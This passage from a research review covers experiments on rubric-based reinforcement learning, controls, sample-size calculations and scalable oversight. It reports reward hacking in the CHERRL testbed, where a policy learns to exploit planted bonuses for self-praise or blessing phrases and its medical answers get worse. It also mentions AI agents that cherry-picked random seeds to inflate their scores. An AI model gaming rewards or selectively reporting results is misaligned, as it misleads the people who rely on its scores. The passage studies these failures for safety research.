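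The study closest to the full design, *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), concerns social understanding, with tasks such as detecting humour or working out what someone intends. Qwen3.5-9B served as the policy and also wrote the rubrics. The policy was trained without human labels and then evaluated on tests that had them. Each figure for a trained policy is an average of three runs.

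| Test | Before training | Fixed rubrics | Tests comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentQA (intentions) | 55.3 | 55.6 | 58.5 |
| MOSEI (sentiment) | 64.9 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 63.1 | 64.7 | 69.5 |
| PrefEval (user preferences) | 44.7 | 56.5 | 75.4 |

The last column comes from Ong and colleagues' own method. If the policy has interpreted "Nice job" both as praise and as sarcasm, a frozen copy of the original model writes tests to distinguish the two, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words, and then checks the recording for that evidence. The same model wrote the criteria in both columns, but it was far more useful when it could see which answers it had to separate. So a lack of knowledge in that model can't be what kept the policy trained on fixed rubrics below the level in the last column.

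The main comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the correct labels, so we can't calculate PGR from it. It also doesn't show results for the questions where the rubric author was wrong and the policy was right. None of these studies used human rubric authors whose skill had been measured, and no experiment seems to have compared novices' rubrics with specialists' on a test with an answer key.

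Burns and colleagues also pointed out that using small models in place of human supervisors could make the results too optimistic. A strong model may find a small model's mistakes hard to imitate because they follow no familiar pattern, but it has read a great deal of human writing, so it may find human mistakes much easier to learn. A policy might therefore learn more mistakes from rubrics written by students than from equally accurate rubrics written by a small model.

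### Rubrics with planted conventions

Researchers can measure the effect of a single criterion by adding one they know to be arbitrary. Suppose two antibiotics, X and Y, are equally good for a common infection, and before training, the policy recommends each half the time. One copy of the policy trains on rubrics that ask for X, another on rubrics that ask for Y, and a third on the same rubrics without either criterion. If the first copy then recommends X in 90% of its answers and the second recommends X in 15%, the choice of criterion makes a difference of 75 percentage points. The third copy shows how much the policy's preference drifts without either criterion.

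The next step is to plant a criterion that requires the worse of two treatments in an otherwise sound rubric, and measure how long the model keeps giving the better answer during training. Varying the wording would also be useful, because a criterion that requires "an effective antibiotic, such as X" allows Y, but the verifier may still be more likely to pass answers that mention X.

An existing testbed does something similar with verifiers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, which adds a known bias to an otherwise ordinary rubric score:

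$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The testbed records the two parts separately, so researchers can see when the policy starts to optimize for the bonus. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks. In each run, they planted a single preference, which was for certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format.

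The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which this began. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, and is above 1 if the feature was more common in good ones.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
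| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

The policy found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the remaining two runs, with blessing phrases in instruction tasks and the planted format in medical ones, the policy never began to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time. In an experiment with planted conventions, researchers could easily mistake such a result for resistance to the rubric. The experiment should therefore use conventions that the policy already follows some of the time and run for several hundred steps.

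Clean training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, even though the policy discovered that bonus late. With the bonus for blessing phrases, which the policy exploited much earlier, the score ended at 43.2.

A larger bonus made exploitation begin sooner, but the planted format then took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of the answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Wang and colleagues attribute this slow spread to the format being hard to produce, since the model managed it in only 66% of attempts even when asked. GRPO's rescaling may also contribute, since it removes much of the difference between large and small bonuses when the other scores are nearly equal.

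CHERRL rewards additions that have nothing to do with the task. A policy can praise itself and still recommend the best drug, so these runs don't show how quickly a policy would abandon a better answer if a criterion rewarded a worse one. No published study appears to have planted criteria of that kind. Such an experiment would also be narrower than the other two designs, because the experimenters would put the bad criterion in the rubric deliberately. It could measure how much harm one bad criterion does among 20 good ones, but not how often real rubric authors write bad ones.

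### Controls

Each design has to compare the trained policy with the untrained one, because PGR alone can mislead. It also needs a policy that imitates the rubric authors' own answers. If the policy loses as many of its better answers under rubric training as under imitation, the rubric has given it little extra freedom. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a model fine-tuned on expert answers scored 20.4% on HealthBench, compared with 34.8% for one trained on physicians' rubrics. The same comparison on questions where the physicians were wrong would be much more informative.

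Training with an uninformative rubric shows how much improvement comes from training itself. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the Qwen model had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%.

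In a weak-to-strong experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics answers from a model that scored only 4.3% on the test. The student rose from 18.9% to 26.0%, close to the 27.4% it reached with correct answers. The student may have learned a lot from the weak answers, or almost any reward might have helped. A run with random rewards would show which. For rubrics, researchers could also score responses to each prompt with the rubric from a different prompt. That would still reward general habits, such as clear warnings, but not content specific to the question.

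A run with a stronger verifier separates the rubric authors' mistakes from grading mistakes. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained with the weak verifier reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising at the end. The strong verifier still made errors that favoured the policy, such as passing an answer that was merely on the right topic. These were the same kinds of errors the weak verifier made, but there were about one seventh as many.

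Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without a verifier. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy absorbs the rubric. In their four runs, it closely tracked the scores from a panel of stronger judges, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, so it can help researchers choose a checkpoint. But the judges used the rubric too, so the measure would look just as good if the policy were absorbing the rubric authors' mistakes, and it can't show whether their knowledge caps the model.

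Blind comparisons also need answers of similar length, because judges may prefer the longer answer for its coverage or the shorter one for its clarity. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports both raw win rates and win rates adjusted for length and style. Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), answers to instruction-following prompts became 33% shorter while the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. That test had only 81 prompts, and the team also used them to choose the best checkpoint, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would on new prompts.

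Finally, each condition needs several training runs, with different random seeds chosen in advance and every run reported. Wen and colleagues found that their AI agents repeatedly tried new seeds and kept the ones that scored best. People can do the same unintentionally if they rerun only the experiments that disappoint them.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose judges compare the trained policy's answers with the authors' and prefer the policy's 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the experiment needs

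$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

independent comparisons. A 60% win rate needs only about 190, while a 52% win rate needs about 4,900. With 81 prompts, as in *Autorubric*, a blind comparison would reliably detect only a win rate of about 65% or more.

Verdicts from several judges on the same pair of answers aren't independent. If three judges assess each pair and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs twice as many verdicts, about 1,560 across 520 pairs. That still reduces the number of prompts, but each one takes three times as much judging.

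Having judges compare more answers can't make up for too few training runs. If the true win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, a 5-point lead in a single run could be luck.

The prediction that a policy levels off at the authors' standard takes more data to support, because a result that isn't significantly different from 50% may just come from a small sample. Even with 780 comparisons split evenly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46.5% to 53.5%. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a lead they would treat as no lead.

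The guideline experiment needs fewer cases because it counts recommendations instead of preferences. If old-guideline rubrics made the policy lose 15% of the new recommendations it had already learned, and new-guideline rubrics only 5%, about 140 such recommendations per group would be enough to detect the difference. Qwen2.5-7B has learned about 370, which would be enough to analyse replacements and additions separately.

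### Who can judge answers that pass the experts

A panel of physicians can prefer a model's answer to a colleague's, but it can't reliably reward an improvement that its members don't recognise. The three designs avoid this problem by judging answers against a newer guideline, an answer key or a convention the experimenter chose. However, this means somebody already knows the better answer, and the policy has often read it. Burns and colleagues raised the same concern about their own experiments, where strong models may have done well because their training text already contained human-level work. The designs can therefore show whether a rubric suppresses knowledge the policy already has, but not whether the policy can discover something new while training on that rubric.

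Testing for discoveries requires evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' opinion, such as later outcomes. The authors and the policy could each predict which arm of an ongoing clinical trial will do better and give their reasons, and researchers would compare the predictions with the results. A poor argument can lead to a correct prediction by luck, so this requires many trials and may take years. Experiments can give faster answers in some fields. If a chemist and a policy propose different ways to make a compound, a laboratory can try both and measure the yields.

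When nobody can test an answer as a whole, people can still check its parts. A treatment plan may rest on a drug interaction, a dose calculation and the result of a published trial, and different specialists can verify each of these. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops this idea for tasks that no single expert can fully verify, using labels that only rule an answer out. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't a heart condition. These checks can expose a false claim, but a plan whose claims are all true can still be wrong for the patient.
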